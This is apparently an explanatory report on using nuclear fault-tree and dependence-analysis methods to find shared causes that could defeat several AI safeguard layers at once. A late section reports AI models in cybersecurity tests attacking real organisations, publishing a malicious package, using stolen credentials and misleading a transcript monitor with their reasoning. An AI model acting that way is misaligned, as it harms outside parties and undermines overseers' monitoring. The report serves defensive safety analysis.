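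### Running the search on the AI example

The AI company's fault tree has only eight cut sets, so a reader can check the whole search by hand. The analyst starts with the ordinary probabilities and chooses a truncation limit. At 10⁻⁵ per harmful proposal, only the cut set with three wrong decisions remains. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁶ adds three more cut sets and raises the total by 8 percent, which fails the 5 percent test, so the analyst tries 10⁻⁷. That would raise the total by only another 0.15 percent, so the analyst accepts 10⁻⁶, and the software drops the other four cut sets.

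Those four account for less than 0.2 percent of the calculated risk. Nothing in the total suggests a problem, and an auditor who repeated the test would get the same result.

The analyst now sets the three release failures, R2, J2 and H2, to 1.0 and solves the tree again at the same limit.

| Cut set | Ordinary values | At a limit of 10⁻⁶ | With R2, J2 and H2 at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, J1, H1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | Kept | 0.000125 |
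| R1, J1, H2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Kept | 0.0025 |
| R1, J2, H1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Kept | 0.0025 |
| R2, J1, H1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Kept | 0.0025 |
| R1, J2, H2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Dropped | 0.05 |
| R2, J1, H2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Dropped | 0.05 |
| R2, J2, H1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Dropped | 0.05 |
| R2, J2, H2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Dropped | 1 |

All eight cut sets remain in the second run. The combination of three release failures moves from last place to first, replacing the combination of three wrong decisions, which drops to last. An engineer reading the new list from the top first sees that a disabled filter, a detached judge and a missing review route are together enough to let a harmful action through. The engineer can then check whether one release could cause all three.

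This example has only eight cut sets, so the search just changed their order, but if there were a million, an engineer would need the search to find this combination.

### Ranking what the search finds

Analysts use importance measures to decide which combinations to examine first. Weglian gives the formulas for the common ones. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the fraction of the total risk that involves it:

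Fussell-Vesely importance = (P − P₀) / P

P is the probability of the top event with ordinary values, and P₀ is its probability if the event in question never happens. An event with a high score is one whose prevention would reduce the risk a lot. Risk achievement worth shows how much worse things would be if the event were certain:

Risk achievement worth = P₁ / P

P₁ is the probability of the top event when the event being assessed has a probability of 1. In the AI example, R2 on its own has a Fussell-Vesely importance of about 2 percent and a risk achievement worth of about 20. So faulty filter releases contribute little to the calculated risk, but a harmful proposal that arrives while the filter is off is about 20 times more likely to succeed than an average one.

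Analysts can apply the same measures to a whole combination. With the ordinary values, the three release failures together account for about 0.0015 percent of the total risk. If all three were certain, harm would be certain too, making the top event about 7,400 times as likely as with the ordinary values. The search is meant to find combinations like this, which contribute very little to the risk but could greatly increase it, because an error in the assumption of independence would matter most for them.

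Truncation can also distort these measures. If the software has dropped the cut sets that contain an unlikely event, analysts can't tell from the remaining list how bad the event would be. Weglian therefore advises analysts who need an accurate risk achievement worth to solve the model again with the event's probability set to 1.0, the same step used to search for combinations.

Grobbelaar and colleagues calculate importance from the run with raised error probabilities to see how much each combination could matter if its errors turn out to be dependent. In that run of the AI example, the three release failures account for 86 percent of the total, and the three wrong decisions account for about 0.01 percent.

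### Why the raised results are not risk estimates

The right-hand column of the table adds up to about 1.16, which can't be a probability. The total is too high partly because of double counting, since each release failure has a probability of 1 and appears in four cut sets. The more accurate formula in analysts' software would give exactly 1. Neither figure measures how often harmful actions get through.

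Each line of the column can still be read as the probability that the rest of the cut set occurs, given that the raised failures have happened. The 0.05 for R1, J2 and H2 means that with the judge detached and the review route off, a harmful action still has to pass through a gap in the filter's rules, which happens 5 percent of the time. The 1 for R2, J2 and H2 means that nothing is left to stop the action.

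The order of the list therefore shows how much protection would remain after a joint failure, not how likely that failure is. This table alone doesn't justify moving the company's budget from the judge's accuracy to the release process. If three unconnected teams ran three unconnected release systems, the figure of 2 × 10⁻⁹ could be about right, and the combination would belong back at the bottom of the list. Someone has to examine the release process to find out whether it works that way. The analyst can put back a realistic joint probability only after that examination, and usually after another run with smaller seed values that keep the known combinations on the list.

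### Choosing which events to raise

The choice of R2, J2 and H2 made the search look easier than it is, because it happened to match the hidden shared cause. Other choices would have given different results at the same limit:

| Events set to 1.0 | Cut sets kept | The three release failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Dropped |
| H1 only | 5 | Dropped |
| R1, J1 and H1 | 7 | Dropped |
| R2, J2 and H2 | 8 | Kept, in first place |
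| All six | 8 | Kept, tied with all the others |

An analyst who took "human error" to mean a reviewer's mistake would raise only H1 and recover one of the four missing cut sets. An analyst worried about shared blind spots might raise all three wrong decisions, which would recover three of the four but miss the combination of release failures. Raising all six events keeps every cut set but gives each a value of 1, so they can't be ranked.

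For a small tree, a sensible compromise is to raise the probabilities of all events in one run, which gives a complete list of combinations, and then raise one suspected group at a time to see which combinations leave the least protection. In a large model, the first run may fail to produce a solution. In that case, the analyst has to decide in advance which failures could plausibly be connected, and may miss unsuspected connections.

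Nuclear practice gives only partial guidance here, because analysts raise the probabilities of errors that operators could make after an accident has begun. For errors made beforehand, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance, He and colleagues say that analysts can find the connections between them by examining the parallel sets of equipment within one safety function. The release failures in the AI example are closer to maintenance errors, because somebody makes them before the harmful proposal arrives. Raising their probabilities extends the nuclear method to a kind of error that reactor analysts usually handle differently.

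Raising error probabilities can help find combinations of failures that an analyst might not think to look for. Two parallel pumps look alike, so an analyst will naturally ask whether the same mistake could disable both. That question is less likely to occur to anyone looking at a rule filter, a judge model and a review queue, which look nothing alike and may belong to different teams.

The distinction between human and automated errors is also less useful for AI safeguards. J1 is a model's mistake, but it can share a cause with a reviewer's mistake, for instance if the model and the reviewer rely on the same misleading summary. A search that raised the probability of H1 but not J1 would underestimate that connection.

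### Setting the value to 1.0 and not to TRUE

Fault tree software often lets the analyst make a failure certain in two ways, by giving it a probability of 1.0 or by setting it to the logical value TRUE. The two settings produce different cut sets, and only 1.0 works for this search.

According to the NRC's risk assessment handbook, when an analyst sets an event to TRUE, the program removes the event and the branches it makes irrelevant from the tree, then solves what is left. If the analyst sets the event's probability to 1.0 instead, it stays in the tree as an ordinary event that is certain to occur. The handbook usually recommends TRUE for the failure of a real component at a plant, because the analyst wants to see the plant's risk once that component has failed.

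In a search for combinations, pruning removes the very thing the analyst is looking for. If R2 is TRUE, then "R1 OR R2" is true whatever happens to R1, and the whole bracket for the filter disappears:

Top event = (J1 OR J2) AND (H1 OR H2)

This has four cut sets of two failures each, none of which includes the filter. If R2, J2 and H2 are all TRUE, all three brackets disappear and the program reports that the top event is certain. No cut sets remain, so the analyst cannot see which failures combine to cause it.

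### Failures that are missing from the tree

Raising a probability can only reveal events that are already in the tree. Suppose the review team had forgotten to list H2, the release that switches off routing to reviewers. The tree would have four cut sets, all containing H1. With R2 and J2 at 1.0, the cut set with the highest value would be R2, J2 and H1, at 0.05. The analyst would conclude that even if the filter and the judge both failed, a reviewer would still catch 95 percent of harmful actions. But the same release could also have switched off the routing, and then no reviewer would see those actions.

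The search makes this mistake more persuasive because it appears to have tested the worst case. Lower truncation limits, faster computers, and Park and Jung's proposed upper bound wouldn't help. The same goes for any route around all three layers.

Weglian recommends checking the list for anything that should be there but isn't, such as a single failure that would be enough by itself, a manual backup to an automatic system, or a symmetry between similar parts. Here, the filter and the judge each have a release failure, but human review has none. An engineer who noticed this would probably ask how actions reach the reviewers and whether a release could keep them from getting there.

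### Use on AI safeguards

Literature searches have found no published case of anyone using this method on an AI developer's safeguards, though a company may have done so privately. The evidence that raising error probabilities recovers lost combinations comes from reactor models, and the AI example above shows only how the arithmetic would work.

Computing power is unlikely to limit the search. Even ten layers with four failures each would give about a million combinations, fewer than the cut sets that Grobbelaar and colleagues obtained from their smaller reactor model in 2014. However, the developer would first need a fault tree that covers all its layers, including their operational failures.

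It would also have to keep the results up to date. Ulrich and colleagues point out that even minor changes to a reactor model mean repeating the analysis, which is one reason Thornsbury and colleagues developed a method that starts from shared causes instead. A reactor's design changes slowly, but an AI company may change its filter rules, judge model and review thresholds several times in a month. Any of these changes could create a combination that the last search could not have found.

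## Deciding which combinations share a cause

Joint failures are usually too rare to count, so analysts need another way to tell which combinations on the list share a cause. Nuclear analysts ask how people do the work and judge from the answers how strongly one error would lead to another.

### Questions about two human errors

The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) tells analysts to look for these links between errors in the same cut set:

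- The same people are responsible for both actions.
- The actions come so close together that the crew may carry one reading of the situation into the next.
- The same or related cues and procedures prompt both actions, with few other steps in between.
- Similar conditions, such as stress or poor training, affect both.
- People perform both actions in a similar way, in or near the same place.
- The crew's view of whether one action is necessary may influence its decision about the other.

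If all or nearly all of these hold, the analyst should generally assume very high or complete dependence. If only one or two hold, the analyst has to judge how strong each link is.

In a hypothetical case, a crew leaves a backup pump off because it mistakenly thinks a pressure gauge is faulty. Ten minutes later, that gauge is the only sign that the crew should open a valve. The same crew, still distrusting the gauge, will probably leave the valve shut too. If a new shift had taken over and had a second gauge to check, the analyst would have much less reason to expect another error.

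Analysts also ask whether the crew did something right between the two errors. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) presents a newer NRC method that normally examines two errors for dependence only if no relevant human success separates them. A success may show that the crew has dropped its mistaken view, according to *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), a review for a group of Nordic nuclear organisations. Analysts can easily miss such a success because a cut set usually lists only failures, so they have to check the event tree for what happened between the errors. *Dependencies in HRA* also gives other grounds for treating errors as independent, including a long interval, distinct cues, and different crews working under low stress.

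### From answers to a level of dependence

Most methods use the five levels of dependence between errors from a 1983 handbook known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction): zero, low, moderate, high and complete. Zero means the first error doesn't affect the probability of the second, and complete means the second is certain to follow the first. Each level in between has a formula for the second error's probability.

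A decision tree takes the analyst from the answers to a level. Each question is a fork, and each path ends at one of the five levels. The tree in the HRA Calculator covers crew, timing, location, stress, available resources, shared thinking behind the two actions, and any success in between. The paths below come from an invented and much simpler tree:

| Relevant success in between? | Same people? | Same cue? | Close in time? | Dependence |
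|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Zero |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Moderate |
| No | No | No | Yes | Low |
| No | No | No | No | Zero |

In the method that Kichline and colleagues describe, the analyst first checks whether two errors are completely dependent. They are if they involve the same procedure, a flaw in that procedure is the likely reason for the earlier error, and nobody has a chance to recover from the flaw before the later one. Otherwise, the analyst answers five yes-or-no questions about shared functions or systems, time, people, location and procedure. The analyst treats the errors as independent if every answer is no, and analyzes them further if any answer is yes.

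That analysis has to explain how the earlier error would change the circumstances of the later one. The earlier error might leave less time, use up people or equipment, or pass on a mistaken understanding. The analyst can discount a link with good reason, such as a second crew or a different kind of cue that would correct the misunderstanding. An analyst who lacks the information to rate a link's effect as low, medium or high should choose high. In the method's quick screening, a shared procedure can add up to 0.35 to the later error's probability, while a shared location can add at most 0.02.

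Judging dependence from a checklist of shared factors can exaggerate it. He and colleagues recount a simulator study in which some crews failed to start an emergency cooling method before the plant's steam generators boiled dry. All of those crews started it later, before the core would have been damaged, when they had more time, clearer readings and fewer competing tasks. Most of the analyst teams that had predicted the results expected more failures at this later stage. The scenario was unusual for a risk assessment, but the study concluded that analysts should pay more attention to how a situation develops and less to fixed facts such as "same crew" or "same procedure". An analyst who assigns a high level of dependence should be able to describe how one failure would cause the other.

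### Causes of joint failure in operating events

Presley and colleagues listed such explanations from psychological research and reviews of real events. One is a mistaken belief about the plant's condition, which can lead a crew to dismiss readings that point to the correct response. Because emergency procedures are well tested, the researchers think such a belief would last through a whole accident only if something significant had been wrong beforehand, such as an error in the procedures, badly misleading instruments, or a training simulator that behaves differently from the plant.

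A crew can also miss one cue that should have prompted several actions. Those actions then all fail together, even if the crew could have performed each one correctly. Poor displays, gaps in training and unfamiliar situations make a missed cue more likely.

Workload and distraction affect everything a crew does during an accident. When interruptions arrive faster than people can deal with them, the backlog grows until an organisation that normally copes well can no longer keep up. In one event, a field operator bumped a breaker and cut power to some instruments while the crew was already handling another problem. An earlier mistake can have a similar effect by leaving the crew with less time and a plant in worse condition.

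Many of these causes stem from organisational faults, such as poor maintenance, inadequate procedures and known defects that nobody has fixed. These faults often produce latent failures, which exist before the accident and go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. An active failure has an immediate effect. Presley and colleagues report four latent failures for every active one in real events, a figure they take from a 2002 survey of research on safety culture. They also cite a review of 35 operating events, most of which involved between 6 and 12 small failures that would not have mattered individually.

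The ratio is a reason to look for connections in what people did weeks earlier as well as in what they do during an emergency, though it is not a probability for any particular plant and may not hold for AI companies. Nuclear analysts often leave out the earlier connections. Of 16 organisations that answered a survey by He and colleagues, 94 percent modelled dependence among errors made after an accident has begun. Half did so for earlier errors affecting parallel equipment within one safety function. Only one organisation answered yes for earlier errors affecting several functions, and it was still studying the problem.

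### Questions for AI safeguards

The nuclear questions ask about crews and control rooms, but most have a counterpart for AI safeguards. An analyst could use a list like this:

| Question about operators | Question about two AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Same people? | Do both run on the same base model, or does one team maintain both? |
| Same training? | Did both learn from the same data, or did developers tune both on the same test set? |
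| Same cue? | Do both rely on the same activity log or summary? |
| Same procedure? | Do both follow the same policy text or take settings from the same configuration file? |
| Close in time? | Can one release change both? |
| Same place? | Do both run on the same servers or depend on the same account? |
| Success in between? | Would any check reveal the earlier failure before the later one matters? |

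A shared test set is easy to overlook because it doesn't make either safeguard fail, but it lets the same weakness remain in both. If the test set contains no harmful commands disguised as routine maintenance, developers can tune a filter and a judge until both pass every test and still not know whether either catches such commands. This is a latent failure of the kind Presley and colleagues describe.

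Some reasons for treating human errors as independent don't apply to AI models. A few hours and a change of shift may correct a crew's misunderstanding, but two models built on the same base model are as likely to misread the same input next month as they are today. A correct answer between two errors also gives little reason to treat a model's errors as independent. An operator who gets something right may have realised what is wrong with the plant, but a judge model that blocks one harmful action still has any blind spot it had before.

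### Judging the combinations in the example

The combination at the top of the raised list for the AI company was R2, J2 and H2, in which releases disable the rule filter, detach the judge and switch off the routing to human reviewers. Suppose an engineer takes the questions to the people who run the releases. They explain that one release process delivers changes to all three layers, one configuration file contains the settings that turn each layer on, and the same person approves every change. Nobody sends a test action through after a release to check that the layers still work.

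Almost every answer reveals a link, and the engineer can describe how the joint failure would happen. For example, someone enters the wrong setting in the configuration file, the approver misses it, and all three layers stop checking the agent's actions at the same time. Nobody discovers the mistake until someone notices that alerts are missing.

The engineer judges the dependence to be high but not complete, because each team also makes small releases that affect only its own layer, so one layer can be off while the others work. The probabilities used earlier are consistent with this. H2 has a probability of 0.002 and R2 has a probability of 0.001, so at least half of the harmful proposals that arrive while the routing is off must arrive while the filter is on.

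The same questions give different answers for other combinations:

| Cut set | What the engineer finds | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| R2, J2, H2 | One release process, configuration file and approver, with no check afterwards | High |
| R2, J2, H1 | The release process links R2 and J2. With both layers off, reviewers face a longer queue | High for R2 and J2, low or moderate for H1 |
| R1, J2, H2 | The release process links J2 and H2. R1 is an old gap in the written rules | High for J2 and H2, zero for R1 |
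| R1, J1, H1 | All three layers follow one safety policy, and the judge's base model writes the reviewer's summaries | Dependent, but the level needs measurement |

In the second row, the filter and judge failures make the reviewer's mistake (H1) more likely by increasing the reviewer's workload. The filter and the judge normally block many bad actions before a person sees them. When both are off, those actions reach the reviewer, who has less time for each one. The release itself does not directly cause the mistake.

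The three wrong decisions in the last row are harder to assess by asking questions. The engineer can find out that the judge and the reviewer use the same base model, but not how often that model leads both to the wrong decision. The company can test that by giving the layers the same harmful actions and counting how many get past more than one.

These judgements can change when the company changes its practices. For example, if the release team began sending a harmless test action through each layer after every release, it would find most joint outages within minutes, and the engineer would have a specific reason to lower the level for R2, J2 and H2.

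### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Developers also combine techniques meant to make the model itself safe, and these can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai examined seven of them. Three are practical with current models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification builds up a model's abilities from small tasks that a person has defined. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

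Dung and Mai then listed seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail. They used published research and their own reasoning to mark each technique as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear under each condition. Of the 49 entries, 27 are "vulnerable" and three are "unclear".

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model generalises from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |
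| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early on to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| Training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
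| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

The three practical techniques share five weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, so on this analysis, adding one to the other would cover no new condition. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on.

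Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but would be expensive or less capable, so companies under competitive pressure may not adopt them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because, according to the table, they share only one vulnerability, dangerous generalisation. It is not yet known whether developers can combine the two in a leading model.

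Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Their text and table also conflict in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but accept in the text that it may be prone to both. The overall pattern therefore deserves more confidence than any single entry. Even a correct entry would show only that a technique might fail under some condition, not how often two techniques would fail on the same case.

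### One misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

One mistake can weaken several barriers that look unrelated, as a real case shows. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it added a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed.

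In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials stolen from that firm to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,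 then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

The misconfiguration did not affect every barrier in the same way:

| Barrier | Condition during the tests | Connection with the misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Open to the internet | Removed directly |
| The model's own restraint | Models treated real systems as part of the exercise | Made the prompt's statement about internet access false |
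| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Switched off so that testers could measure the models' full abilities | Removed the isolation that made switching them off acceptable |
| Live monitoring and transcript review | Too limited to catch the attacks in progress | Did not cause the gap, but made it dangerous |
| Limits in the prompt on permitted targets | Missing | None, a separate omission |

An analyst who counted five barriers would have greatly overestimated the protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged in August that the tests had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. In a fault tree, the misconfiguration would nearly be a cut set by itself. The main remaining safeguard was the models' restraint, and the prompt had given them a false reason to think their actions were harmless.

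The false statement may explain only part of the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that assessment in September after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the evidence suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 changed little when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration therefore exposed Mythos 5's tendency to reason its way past warning signs, and correcting the prompt might not have been enough to prevent its attacks. These are Anthropic's own findings, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

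Anthropic also tested whether monitors it used elsewhere would have caught the attacks. One that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. For Mythos 5, this monitor would have shared the false premise of the model it was checking, so adding it to the tests would only have appeared to add an independent layer. The cyber classifiers did not have this weakness and would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July.

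Some of Anthropic's later changes make the barriers less dependent on one another. Its guidance for outside testers now requires them to verify the network configuration before each evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if a wrong network setting makes that claim false.

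## Replacing raised values with realistic joint probabilities

The engineer at the AI company judged the three release failures to be highly dependent, but still needs a number for the calculation. Nuclear analysts usually get one from THERP's formulas, which many later methods have adopted, according to the review *Dependencies in HRA* by He and colleagues.

### The five formulas

In each formula, p is the second error's probability considered on its own. The result is its probability once the first error has happened.

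| Dependence | Formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three middle formulas move p part of the way towards 1. Low dependence covers 5 percent of the distance, moderate about 14 percent and high 50 percent. When p is small, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the level of dependence. Low dependence never gives less than 0.05, however rare the second error is by itself. If better training cut p from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability of the second error after a first would only fall from 0.060 to 0.050.

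With three or more errors, the analyst takes them in order and counts only the influence of each error on the next. In the reactor example from Grobbelaar and colleagues, the dependent value of 0.5 for the second error matches the formula for high dependence, and the value of 0.06 for the third matches the formula for low dependence.

### Where the percentages came from

Swain and Guttmann, who wrote the handbook, explained their choice of percentages in a 1980 draft for the NRC. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint errors look too unlikely. Two errors with probabilities of 0.003 each would have had a joint probability of about 0.00004 at low dependence. They also rejected levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the distance to 1, because even low dependence would then have raised a rare error's probability to about 0.25. They chose percentages that gave results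 they found believable, but called these values interim and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem.

Swain and Guttmann preferred real data, and sometimes their own direct estimates, to the formulas. In one case, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment and has a 0.01 chance of setting it up wrongly. If that happens, the technician will miscalibrate the first instrument without noticing. When the second also seems to need adjusting, nine technicians in ten will become suspicious and check the equipment. The tenth will miscalibrate the second and third as well. The joint probability of miscalibrating all three is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001. The 0.1 is a judgement about how a technician would react and did not come from any of the five levels.

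More than four decades later, the formulas are unchanged. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, criticise them for having no documented technical basis and try to estimate the percentages from experiments. They replace the five levels with a continuous scale:

Degree of dependence = (observed probability of the second error after the first − p) / (1 − p)

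A result of 0 means independence and 1 means complete dependence. Yang and Park applied this measure to student operators raising a simulated reactor's power from 2 to 50 percent. The degree of dependence ranged from 20 to 100 percent across eight pairs of actions, so every pair was above THERP's figure for moderate dependence.

These results are preliminary and don't justify raising all the percentages. Both actions failed in only one or two of the 12 to 16 runs behind each estimate. Yang and Park also set p to 0.001, a standard value from another method, although the students failed the first listed action in a quarter of the runs. If p should have been much higher, the errors were less dependent than the estimates suggest.

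### Objections to the formulas

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, show that THERP's formulas can violate the laws of probability. In their example, the first event has a probability of 0.7 and the second has a probability of 0.04. The two can't happen together more often than the second happens, so their joint probability can't exceed 0.04. THERP gives 0.7 with complete dependence and about 0.06 even with low dependence.

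Whether this is a contradiction depends on what p means. The handbook defines it as the error's probability when no other task affects it. Under that definition, dependence makes the second error more frequent overall, so 0.04 is no longer an upper limit. But if p comes from counting every occurrence of the error, whatever happened before it, Herberger and Boring are right. Error rates that an AI company takes from its logs would normally be counted this second way.

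Herberger and Boring propose formulas that keep the probability within the ceiling. They first calculate the highest probability the second event could have after the first, which in their example is 0.04 / 0.7, or about 0.057. High dependence is halfway between p and that maximum, and each lower level halves the distance from p. They also allow for negative dependence, where one error makes the next less likely, as when an operator who has failed to start one pump takes more care with another.

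Another objection is that Swain and Guttmann designed their approach for small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches, as Whaley and Kelly (2012) point out in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*. A human failure event in a reactor model usually contains many such steps. Whaley and Kelly think that dependence between whole events is the exception, and that analysts should assume it only when they can give a compelling reason, such as a misunderstanding that lasts from one event to the next. If an operator understands the situation but presses the wrong button by accident, that slip does not make a later error more likely.

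Simulator results support some of this criticism. In the emergency cooling study described earlier, most analyst teams used a model based on THERP, and most of their estimates for the later action were above the range that the crews' performance supported.

The NRC has developed an alternative that does not use the five levels, according to NRC slides. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, describe two ways to calculate the second error's probability. In the detailed version, the analyst recalculates it from the changed circumstances. The quick version combines the amounts that the relevant links add. Suppose an error has a probability of 0.01 on its own, and that a shared procedure adds 0.35 and a shared location adds 0.02. The combined probability is:

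1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.37

This method shows which link matters most, here the procedure, whereas a THERP level gives a single number for all the links. The NRC invited public comment on the method in its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register. Yang and Park report that most alternatives have stayed at the research stage and that the field still relies on THERP.

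### Putting joint values back into the model

Once analysts have a joint probability for each combination, they have to put it into every cut set where that combination occurs. Grobbelaar and colleagues do this with recovery rules, instructions that the software applies to the list of cut sets after solving the tree. They describe two kinds of rule that keep the individual errors visible:

- A multiplier leaves the errors at their ordinary probabilities and adds a correction factor. In the reactor example, the factor is the joint probability with dependence, 3 × 10⁻⁴, divided by the independent product, 10⁻⁸, or 30,000.
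- A joint event sets the errors to 1.0 and adds a new event with the joint probability, here 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The analyst could also replace the errors with one combined event, but anyone reviewing the cut set would then find it harder to see what went wrong.

The software applies only one rule to each cut set, so it has to try the largest combinations first. Suppose it applied a rule for only the first two errors in the reactor example's cut set. Their joint probability is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. If the rule used a multiplier, the third error would keep its ordinary probability of 0.01, and the result would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the correct value. If it used a joint event, the third error would stay at its raised value of 1.0, and the result would be 0.005, about 17 times too high.

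Using joint events also requires a rule for cut sets that contain only one human error. That error's probability is still 1.0 from the earlier step, so the rule has to restore its ordinary value.

The rules change each cut set separately, which causes a small error when the software accounts for overlaps between cut sets. In *Integrated HRA Dependency Treatment in PSA*, He and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-barrier system. An operator error or an equipment fault can defeat each barrier, which gives four cut sets. These add up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ if the two operator errors are independent, but to 1.62 × 10⁻⁴, almost seven times as much, if the second error has a probability of 0.14 after the first. The usual way of inserting the dependent value then overstates the exact result by only about 0.3 percent, so in this case recognising the dependence matters far more than handling the overlaps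 perfectly.

### Seed values

A recovery rule can't correct a cut set that the software has already dropped. Keeping every error at 1.0 in the final calculation would avoid this, but it would also produce a huge number of cut sets and slow the software down, which is a particular nuisance for plants that use the model to monitor risk during operation. Grobbelaar and colleagues therefore replace 1.0 with seed values, which are just high enough to keep the known combinations on the list.

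In their three-error example, the seed value is the cube root of the joint probability with dependence:

∛(3 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.067

With each error probability set to 0.067, their product is 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the software compares the cut set's realistic probability with the truncation limit. The recovery rule then replaces the seeds with the proper joint value, so the seeds don't affect the final probability of any cut set that stays on the list.

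Seeds are harder to choose in real models because one error may belong to hundreds of combinations, and a seed that is high enough for one may be too low for another. Grobbelaar and colleagues' software starts with every error at 1.0 and lowers the values in steps. At each step it checks every recovery rule to ensure that no combination's product falls below the joint probability the rule will insert.

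*Implementation of Conditional Quantification in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal, Wang and Bäckström, 2022) shows how much a calculation without seeds can miss, using an industrial plant model with more than 200 rules for dependent human errors. One calculation kept the ordinary error probabilities, lowered the truncation limit to 10⁻¹² and applied the rules after the search for cut sets. It took almost nine hours and gave a total of 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. Another built the dependence into the search and used a limit of 10⁻⁹. It took less than four hours and gave a total of 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, almost seven times as high.

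Krcal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the first calculation dropping some cut sets before the rules were applied. That calculation also applied only one rule to cut sets that needed several. The researchers could not solve this model with every error probability set to 1.0, and they report no run with intermediate seed values, so the comparison doesn't show how well such values would have worked.

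### Checking the final list

After applying the rules, the software truncates the list again, this time using the realistic values. The analyst then repeats the 5 percent convergence test. If the model is too large to solve at once, Grobbelaar and colleagues solve it separately for each event that could start an accident, then merge the lists.

The final list may contain combinations that nobody has analysed, unless the final limit is at least as high as the search limit and no seed is higher than the value used in the search. One of these conditions often fails, for example when the search stopped at 10⁻¹¹ but the final calculation converges only at 10⁻¹².

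Grobbelaar and colleagues temporarily leave the errors in such combinations at 1.0. They send the combinations back for dependence analysis, write the missing rules and solve the model again. Giving the errors their ordinary probabilities without this analysis would produce a lower total, but it would bring back the assumption of independence that the search was meant to remove.

### The AI example with dependence included

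In the AI company's tree, R2 and J2 each have a probability of 0.001 and H2 has a probability of 0.002. With high dependence, the joint probability of the three release failures is:

P(R2, J2 and H2) = 0.001 × 0.5005 × 0.501 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

Three other cut sets each contain two release failures and one wrong decision. Each pair of release failures now has a joint probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the wrong decision has a probability of 0.05.

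| Cut set | Independent | High dependence between releases |
|---|---|---|
| R2, J2, H2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| R1, J1, H1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| R1, J2, H2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R2, J1, H2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
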